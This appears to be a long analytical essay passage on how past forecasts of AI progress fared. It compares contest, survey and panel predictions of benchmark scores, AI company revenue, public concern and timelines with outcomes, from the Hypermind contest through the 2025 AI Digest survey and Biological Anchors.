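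The inference is partly sound, because a forecaster who expects to raise her probability next year ought to raise it now. A good forecaster's revisions should therefore not run predictably in one direction. If the probability researchers gave to HLMI by a fixed year rose in survey after survey, that would suggest that they react too slowly to new evidence. The HLMI date in the AI Impacts surveys has moved earlier all three times, which would happen one time in eight if each revision were equally likely to go either way. The occupations date moved 28 years later before it moved earlier, the Metaculus dates have gone back and forth, and the AI Futures Project, which publishes timeline models, has revised its medians repeatedly.

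The milestones of 2022 are stronger evidence of forecasts that were too late, because those events happened. However, they involve only question answering, essays and short programs, and mostly a single product. No median date for HLMI from any of the four surveys comes due before 2042. The 2023 respondents did give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, but if that year ends without it, that won't show their forecast was wrong, because they gave that outcome a 90% chance.

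## Contests on AI benchmark results from 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, two contests and an ongoing expert panel have collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. AI systems mostly did better than the forecasters expected. Some forecasters corrected this error within a year, and others expected too much of different technologies.

### The Hypermind contest

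In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. The contestants predicted the highest score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short videos. The fourth uses images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, with small changes designed to fool the system.

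| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Altered CIFAR-10 images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges were well calibrated and the four results independent, two or more would fall outside only about 5% of the time. But both of these results came from language models, so the evidence against the ranges is weaker than that figure suggests.

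The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. The contestants expected it to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, which meant passing 50% after about 46 months. It took 10 months, a duration ratio of 10/46, or 0.22. The error is proportionally as large as that of a building project that takes 4.6 times as long as planned. For the altered images the ratio was above 1, meaning that progress was slower than forecast.

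### How much the first MATH result proves

Google announced the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, progress on MATH would have counted as slower than the forecast of 12.7%. The duration ratio depends much less on the announcement date and would still have been 0.22 after a day's delay. This is a good reason to measure such misses in time as well as in points, though by either measure the first year's result depends on a single model.

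Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution contestants could enter, so some ranges were narrower than the contestants wanted. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, later thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range if he could have chosen any width. The limit doesn't explain his miss on MATH, where he had not used all the width available and was 90% sure that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile anyway.

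The contestants may not have tried very hard. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 to cover all four years, and 60 to 70 people took part, so the average payout was about $80 per person per benchmark. However, Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record and a particular interest in AI. Its members could enter any distribution they liked. Minerva's 2022 score on MATH was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

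The contestants also weren't unusually sceptical about AI. Steinhardt was surprised when he first saw that they expected more than 50% by 2025, and he wasn't sure his own range would have gone that high. He suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have guessed even lower, but nobody had collected researchers' forecasts in advance.

The forecasters had little to extrapolate from, because researchers had published MATH results for only a couple of models. A careful forecaster might have looked at how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which asks a system to supply the last word of a passage, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That one case would justify giving a large jump on MATH more than a negligible chance, though not a central forecast of 50%.

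### The second year's forecasts

After the first results, Steinhardt published the forecasts for June 2023 mentioned earlier, for which the outcomes fell at his 41st percentile on MATH and his 66th on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* he ranked the main groups of forecasters:

1. Metaculus and Steinhardt himself, roughly level
2. AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate contest held in 2022
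3. Superforecasters in the same tournament
4. Hypermind's contestants

Superforecasters are generalist forecasters with strong records in earlier tournaments. Steinhardt was ranking himself, and he acknowledges that two results are a small sample. The tournament had no question about 2023, and he judged its 2024 forecasts mainly by comparing them with newer Metaculus forecasts. Those gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts' 95th percentile.

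Still, Steinhardt's forecast and Metaculus's are the best evidence from these contests that people can correct for a bias towards late dates without overshooting. Knowing about the earlier miss was not enough. Hypermind's contestants had seen the same results and had about four more weeks than Steinhardt to make their second forecasts. Their MATH forecast did well, but the MMLU score of 86.4% was far outside their distribution.

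Steinhardt had said in July 2022 that the contestants' median forecast for MMLU a year later, then 72.5%, looked too low. He estimated that a system combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would score 74.2%, so the median was below what he thought researchers could reach by combining existing methods. Forecasters can compare their forecasts with an estimate of this kind without guessing at future inventions.

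A commenter who had entered both contests suggested other reasons for Hypermind's errors. The site displayed the current score beside each question, which may have anchored less informed contestants, and some contestants may not have updated their forecasts from the previous year. He had declined to answer the MMLU question in these contests because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Outsiders' forecasts can therefore be late partly because companies publish late, even when the forecasters are well calibrated on published results.

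The second year also helps to distinguish a sudden jump from a faster trend. In 2021 Steinhardt noted that 80% on MATH by about 2028 would fit the contestants' forecasts. The best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, which a straight line from their forecast of 52% in 2025 to that point would reach in about May 2027, 69 months after the contest began. Models reached it in 22 months, or 0.32 times as long. The rise from 50% to 70% took about one year instead of the two implied by the line, so progress after Minerva was still faster than forecast, but by a smaller factor than before.

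### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some superforecasters and others experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. From June to October 2022 they made forecasts, debated them and could revise them. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

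| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Presumably the first three figures give the chance of a score at least as high as the one reached. If so, three of the four outcomes were above the superforecasters' 90th percentile. A well-calibrated group would see at least three such outcomes about once in 270 tries if the questions were independent, which they weren't. The evidence against the experts is much weaker. All four outcomes were above the experts' median, but three were below their 80th percentile, and even if the questions were independent, all four outcomes would be above a well-calibrated group's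 median one time in sixteen.

The superforecasters' first-round forecast for MATH in 2024 was lower still, with only a 5% chance of a score above 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% around the time they were making it. They later raised the forecast, and at least one participant cited the Hypermind miss as a warning not to underestimate progress. Steinhardt thinks some of the experts may have heard about Minerva in time for the first round.

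One possible cause is that the participants underestimated how fast spending on AI would grow. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives the superforecasters' forecasts of yearly growth in AI training spending as 6.4% to 11%, and those of the tournament's experts as 5.7% to 19.5%. The research institute Epoch AI had used 34% to 91.4%. Over five years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 1.7, 34% by 4.3, and 91.4% by almost 26. The superforecasters also expected training methods to improve more slowly than Epoch did, and the two differences compound.

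That would be an omitted accelerant in the strict sense, because the forecasters recorded a low figure before the outcome was known. But Epoch's ranges were estimates, and nobody has shown that participants based their benchmark forecasts on their spending forecasts. The superforecasters may have been cautious about AI in general and so given low answers to both kinds of question.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

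On the tournament's climate questions, by contrast, forecasters overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

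The same superforecasters thus expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology, so making them more or less optimistic about technology in general would not have corrected both errors. Forecasts within climate technology have also erred in both directions. The costs of solar power and similar technologies fell faster than experts had forecast, but the superforecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and air capture.

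The domain experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI and climate experts were different people, but both groups expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. The experts' better AI forecasts might therefore reflect a tendency to expect a lot from one's own field, which happened to help in AI and hurt in climate. With so few questions, we can't distinguish that tendency from real knowledge of AI.

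Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but they didn't beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all their forecasts did better than a typical participant, and perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

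According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules scored well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The result is therefore weak evidence about fast-moving benchmarks, where a no-change rule would have done very badly. It does suggest that where a reasonably long trend exists, the trend is a sensible starting point. A forecaster who departs from the trend should be able to name what will speed progress up or slow it down.

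Participants' short-run accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of risk by 2100, so being right about MATH in 2024 may not make someone a better guide to events decades away. Some of the tournament's remaining questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

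### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

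In November and December 2025, panelists predicted the best score on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The median expert had expected this gain to take five years, but it took a few months at most, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was below 0.1.

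That ratio probably overstates the error. The benchmark's organisers keep replacing its problems, so a model could score lower on a later set, although the forecast question will still resolve at 33% or higher. A reader also pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while each of the four best earlier models had solved one. A forecast of 14% meant about two problems, so it was off by about three.

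Luck could account for some of that. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average has about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. If five equally good models take the test independently, there is a 22% chance that at least one does so. Real models' scores aren't independent, but the question counts only the best score, so testing more models makes an unusually high result more likely.

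The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days, may also prove too late. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the main set by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 42% of the main-set problems whose solutions Epoch had kept from OpenAI, and 52% of the others. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% on Tier 4, a smaller set of exceptionally difficult problems. A system that solves nearly all of those should be able to pass 75% on the easier main set, which would make the ratio around 0.2.

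This is less certain because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to part of it, although GPT-5.4 Pro did not do significantly better on the problems OpenAI could see. Epoch AI has also revised the benchmark, which now has 295 problems in the main set and 43 in Tier 4, so a new score does not measure exactly what the panelists forecast.

Neither forecast is due yet and, as described earlier, scoring forecasts early can identify only those that were too cautious. The institute highlighted LiveCodeBench Pro because a model had already exceeded the forecast. LEAP's other predictions for 2026, such as those for data centre capacity, may still turn out to be too high.

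### Task length and the panel's date for AGI

In April and May 2026 the panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI systems would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. When the survey opened, the longest task AI systems could complete at that success rate was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3.

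On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and covered about 84% of the increase experts had expected by December, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Some panelists may have answered after seeing the figure. The experts' forecast could still prove right, but only if there was little further progress that year. For eight-hour tasks, the median expert forecast 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037.

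The same survey asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that could outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

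The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. If we treat the experts' median answers as one person's distribution, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The experts gave 2065 as the year by which the chance would be 75% if AGI came before 2100, so interpolating puts the overall median at about 2057. The question also requires a majority of the panel to agree, which might take some time after the system exists.

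In an early LEAP result, the institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that panelists had been asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030, so the 23% was an expected share of panelists, not the probability of the scenario. The institute then corrected its report.

Superforecasters no longer seem to be more cautious than experts on every AI question. They gave earlier dates for AGI, for eight-hour tasks, and for AI beating a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. On the ForecastBench question, their median was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Superforecasters may have learned from their misses in the 2022 tournament, but nobody can yet tell whether their new dates are more accurate.

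Some of the superforecasters also gave an early ForecastBench date but did not think the result would mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes one who wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Others noted that many questions concern sports, weather or financial data, where AI systems benefit from quick access to information. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this argument, but the point about repeated attempts applies to any contest that counts only the best result.

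### Whether people choose benchmarks that are about to move

A sceptic might say that these contests exaggerate how late AI forecasts usually are. Developers learn little from a test that every system fails completely and soon lose interest in one that every system passes, so contests would use benchmarks whose scores are about to rise quickly.

But the forecasters also knew which benchmarks the organisers had chosen, and could have allowed for this. The choice could explain their errors only if the organisers knew something about the coming rise that the forecasters didn't. That seems unlikely for MATH, because when Steinhardt's group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do, and Steinhardt had worried about that himself. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the programming benchmark, likewise reports that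 the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools.

Selection in hindsight isn't a good explanation either. The organisers of both contests chose their questions before the results existed, and they reported the altered-image benchmark and the climate questions along with the AI surprises. The benchmark result that LEAP highlighted is more open to this criticism, because most of LEAP's forecasts are not yet due.

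Choosing a benchmark could also raise its score by encouraging developers to work on it. That probably happened to some extent with MATH, where researchers set the 2023 record by training GPT-4 further on mathematical problems. But targeted work can't explain every miss, because GPT-4 set the 2023 MMLU record without any extra training for the test, and MMLU was the benchmark that Hypermind's contestants got badly wrong that year.

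The objection is stronger when someone uses these results to correct a forecast about something else. The AI benchmarks with the largest surprises all test language, mathematics or programming, and improvements in language models raised scores on all of them. They are a reasonable reference class for forecasting when a language model will pass a new written test, even if people chose them because progress seemed likely. They are a poor reference class for household robots, and multiplying a robot forecast by MATH's ratio of 0.22 would make little sense.

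Broader sets of AI questions have not always shown the same bias. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. *Personal forecasting retrospective* warns, based on the same analysis, against changing one's mind too much because of MATH and MMLU. The analysis predates the surprises of 2022, so it doesn't show whether forecasters later underestimated progress on these broader questions too.

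## Contests that scored benchmarks alongside compute, revenue and public attention

People who follow AI often say that forecasters underestimate what it can do and overestimate how much it will change the world outside the laboratory. Two contests can be used to test this claim, because forecasters in each answered both kinds of question. The results of a Metaculus tournament that began before the surprises of 2022 mostly fit the claim, but in a survey about 2025, forecasters greatly underestimated the revenue of AI companies.

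### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament's 111 questions in 2019, and Metaculus offered prize money for good forecasts. The questions covered periods from six months to more than six years, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto sorted them into four groups:

- record scores on AI benchmarks
- computing power, such as the best performance per dollar of a graphics chip
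- the number of papers that researchers would post in particular branches of machine learning
- economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies

For each question, he took Metaculus's combined forecast when the question closed and found the percentile at which the outcome fell. Across all 69 questions, he found no significant departure from the even spread of percentiles that unbiased forecasts would give. He used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed spread and an even one. With 69 questions, that gap has to reach about 16 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could have missed a modest bias.

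The errors differed across the four groups. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain an error that small. These opposite errors largely cancelled out in the pooled result.

Forecasts that were too high tended to be far too high. Of the results that fell below the forecast median, more than half were also below the 10th percentile, compared with the fifth expected from well-calibrated forecasts. About 70% of the forecasts did better than spreading the probability evenly over every possible answer, but the average score across all the forecasts was well below that of Metaculus forecasts on other numerical questions.

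### What the other indicators measured

Prieto thought the results were consistent with AI advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lagged behind. But he doubted that some of his indicators had much to do with AI progress. One set of questions was about the TOP500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Scientists mostly use those machines for numerical simulations, and some of the leading ones have no graphics chips, so a forecaster could have been right about AI and still have overestimated the growth of the TOP500.

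The paper counts have a similar problem. Over six months, the number of new papers in a small field may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon afterwards, so they provide little evidence of how well forecasters did once large numbers of people started using these systems.

Computing power is an input to research and papers are a product of it, so neither is really an effect of AI on the world. The economic indicators come closer, but they included the value of large companies that earned most of their money from things other than AI. Technology shares fell sharply in 2022, which would have made some of those forecasts too high even if AI had progressed as expected.

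Metaculus had also run a smaller set of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020. Prieto found no bias in the 34 that had resolved, but these were too few to compare benchmarks with other outcomes. His analysis of the main tournament is therefore the better evidence, although he noted that nobody else had thoroughly checked it.

### Benchmark forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran its survey with the AI Futures Project from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, who predicted the best score that would be reached on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later analysed the results.

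| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Duration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults and requests from real software projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
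| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |

The duration ratios assume that forecasters expected scores to rise in a straight line over the year. Their geometric mean is about 0.87, so progress was slightly faster than forecast overall. That is a much smaller error than the ratio of 0.22 for the first MATH forecasts on Hypermind. (RE-Bench gives 0 for the code a system starts with and 1 for an expert's reference solution, so a score can exceed 1.)

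The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast owes a lot to luck. On 20 December, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median afterwards was about 10 points too high. These errors offset each other in the combined forecast of 40%.

An Epoch AI staff member wrote in May 2025 that he expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, but later concluded that he had given o3 too much weight. OpenAI's own tests gave o3 a score of 24%, while its highest score in Epoch's tests was 18.7%. Epoch's tests also determined the answer to the survey question, so anyone who extrapolated from OpenAI's figure started too high.

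On Cybench, by contrast, the survey gave respondents a starting score that was too low. It listed a record of 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Adding ten points to the median forecast would raise it to 72%, still ten points below the result. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

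The OSWorld forecast first looked close to the recorded result of 66.3%, but the organisers later raised that result to 72.6%, about the same as the 72.4% that computer science students scored on the original tasks. The benchmark's maintainers had changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so neither the forecast nor the students' score is exactly comparable with the result.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Many respondents expected scores to approach the maximum because AI companies cared about the benchmark and trained their models to do well on it. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the shortfall, since other analyses had put the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%.

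OpenAI later found more faults in the benchmark when it audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's "OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on". That is about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a system that had never seen the answers might have struggled to score above 84%. If so, the 88% forecast was too high partly because forecasters trusted the benchmark, and the miss doesn't show that they overestimated AI's programming ability.

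### A revenue forecast with an old starting figure

The survey's largest error was in its revenue forecast. The median respondent predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue times 12) of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The survey listed a starting total of about $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's share of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of December was about $6.4 billion. If respondents made their forecasts by multiplying the figure they were given, the median implies that they expected 3.4-fold growth. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, so the outdated starting figure accounts for about half of the error, measured in ratios, and faster growth than respondents expected accounts for the rest.

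Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, which would be lower. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, made that mistake at first. But she explains in Planned Obsolescence that she reached her forecast of $17 billion by multiplying the survey's starting figure, so the confusion probably didn't affect it. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, only two were clearly thinking of the full-year total.

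The error looks smaller when measured in time. If revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year from $4.7 billion, it would have reached $30.4 billion after about 18 months. It actually took 12 months, a duration ratio of 0.66. Starting from $6.4 billion, the same growth would have taken about 15 months, for a ratio of 0.79. When a quantity grows this fast, a forecast can be off by nearly half in dollars but only a few months late.

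Respondents were also too sure of their revenue forecasts. Some gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, but only 58% of those ranges did, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified. These shares are weak evidence about calibration in general, because a single surprising result makes everyone who answered that question wrong.

Forecasters outside the survey did no better at first. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) had an early median of $15.7 billion, from only seven forecasters. Metaculus later showed an estimate of $29.8 billion from 13 people, but those who forecast during the year can use revenue reports already published.

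### Public concern and OpenAI's risk levels

Respondents made the opposite error about public opinion. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In late 2024, about 0.4% gave answers that Gallup classed as the advancement of computers or technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the actual share was about 0.6%. Some respondents who forecast much higher figures had expected job losses or worries about AI safety to alarm the public.

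This is a narrow measure of concern, because someone can be very worried about AI and still name the cost of living as the biggest problem. Epoch AI also suspects that many respondents chose a round number such as 1% or 2% without thinking hard about the exact figure. To go from 0.4% to 2%, the share would have to grow fivefold.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models, on a scale from low to critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both happened. The median respondent gave a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which Epoch AI counts as having happened too. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score it.

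The weapons result is open to dispute. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the question would have no clear answer. Epoch's later verdict relies on a judgement that GPT-5.2 met the old standard for a high rating. Even if that judgement is right, events with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

Respondents' reasons are more informative. A model could earn the high rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving substantial help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued the first was difficult but underestimated how soon a model could do the second. A forecaster who concentrates on one route will give too low a probability, just as one who concentrates on one team will underestimate the chance that any of several teams breaks a benchmark record.

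These ratings describe what a model could help someone do, so they are better treated as capability forecasts than as evidence about wider effects on society, which is how Epoch AI discusses them. A higher rating doesn't mean that anyone has used the model in an attack.

### The people who answered

AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so its respondents already followed AI closely. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in the field, mostly five years or less. Their median date for HLMI was 2030, compared with 2042 in AI Impacts' survey of published researchers, which ran at about the same time. Part of that gap may be due to wording, because AI Digest asked only about cognitive tasks, while AI Impacts asked about all tasks.

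This group's fairly accurate benchmark forecasts don't show that forecasters in general had stopped underestimating AI. People who expected slower progress may not have taken part, and their forecasts would probably have been too low. The revenue miss is more striking because even these enthusiasts expected too little. They may also have overestimated public concern because they assumed other people would come to share their interest in AI.

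Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who gave later dates. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate, and the later group's slight advantage was not statistically significant. We can't tell from this how sceptics would have done, because most of the later group still expected HLMI before 2040.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that, taken naively, accurate benchmark forecasts would put AI roughly on track for HLMI in 2030. That inference depends on how test scores relate to the ability to do all human work. Epoch cites two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose dates for advanced AI are far apart largely because they disagree about that relationship. Even if both predicted next year's scores correctly, that wouldn't settle which of them is right about HLMI.

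### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest's next survey closed on 25 January 2026. It again covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, along with how much AI speeds up people's work. The questions resolve at the end of December, so the forecasts can't be given final scores yet.

In her own forecasts for the same year, published in January, Cotra expected the leading score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of December. It had reached 167 by September, according to Epoch AI's "GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026). A straight line between her two figures reaches 167 in mid-November, so progress was about two months ahead of her forecast.

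Revenue seems to be further ahead. Cotra's median forecast for the same three companies' revenue in December was $110 billion, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be below $300 billion. "Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says" (Reuters, August 2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. "OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B" (Axios, September 2026) put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but if they are roughly right, the combined revenue of these two companies had passed her median for all three by the end of September.

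An arithmetic error probably contributed. Planned Obsolescence describes $110 billion as about a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion Cotra started from. A fivefold increase would have given about $150 billion. The usual warning about scoring forecasts early also applies.

She also predicted that AI would probably manage five particular tasks by the end of the year and probably wouldn't manage five others. When she reviewed these predictions in Planned Obsolescence in August, she reported that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, and several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. She was unsure whether AI could organise a child's birthday party from start to finish, but was confident that it could not yet organise a wedding for 100 guests.

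She rated progress in logistics as roughly on track, so she hadn't overestimated how soon AI would do practical tasks, even though the result resembles the familiar contrast between tests and practical work. Her larger error was underestimating progress in mathematics. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most real work.

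### Whether forecasters overestimate effects in the world

| Outcome | Metaculus forecasts, to June 2023 | AI Digest forecasts for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low | Slightly too low on average |
| Computing power | Too high | No question |
| Number of papers | Too high | No question |
| Money | Slightly too high, possibly by chance | Much too low |
| Public concern | No question | Too high |

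The first half of the common claim holds up fairly well, especially given the benchmark misses in the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament. It is weaker for 2025, when the errors were smaller and went both ways. Cotra's forecasts for that year reversed the usual pattern, overestimating every benchmark except FrontierMath and badly underestimating revenue.

The second half is too broad. Apart from computing power, forecasters most clearly overestimated attention, from both researchers writing papers and the public. They underestimated revenue, the only direct measure of what people paid for AI. One revenue question can't establish that forecasters usually underestimate economic effects, but it is evidence against a general rule that they overestimate them.

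The two contests also measured money differently. Most of the companies in the Metaculus economic indicators did much more than sell AI, and share prices also depend on interest rates and what investors expect. Binksmith and colleagues left out Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon because their AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest. The resulting figure is closer to what customers spend on AI models, but forecasters may have had less reliable data for extrapolating it.

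Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a company might pay for an AI system that saves its staff no time, or get a great deal of work from a cheap one. Epoch quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue result counts against his claim about usefulness, unless customers were mostly paying for tools that didn't help them.

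There is also reason to expect revenue to arrive sooner than other effects, since an AI company can charge for a system that writes a first draft or part of a program even if a person has to check everything it produces. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, took years after their first demonstrations to sell many rides without a driver. A forecaster who had learned from the Metaculus tournament to lower every prediction about real-world effects would have made the 2025 revenue forecast worse.

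## Timeline models and scenarios compared with events

Three well-known forecasts of advanced AI include their calculations, so we can compare each input with what has happened since and look for sources of error, which contest results seldom reveal. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report (2020) estimated that AGI would arrive around the 2050s. A 2023 essay gave transformative AGI less than a 1% chance by 2043. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, depicted superhuman AI arriving in 2027. None of these dates has passed, so we can score only the inputs and the intermediate predictions.

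### How Biological Anchors produced a date

Cotra assumed that developers could train AGI once they could afford enough computation. She estimated how much computation that would take, how much was available in 2020 and how fast the supply was growing.

Nobody knew how much computation AGI would need, so Ajeya Cotra took a weighted average of several biology-based guesses, which she called anchors. Some started from the computing power of a human brain. The highest counted all the computation animal brains had performed over the course of evolution.

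On the supply side she used effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the arithmetic doubles effective compute on the same chips. If AGI needs R times as much effective compute as today's largest system, and the supply grows g-fold every year, the wait is log R / log g years. For a trillion-fold increase at 3.6-fold growth a year, that is 12/0.556, or about 22 years.

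### An undercounted accelerant

In his review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through more computation. He thinks her date was about twenty years too late and traces most of the error to one input. Alexander rewrote drafts of *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge of how soon AGI will come.

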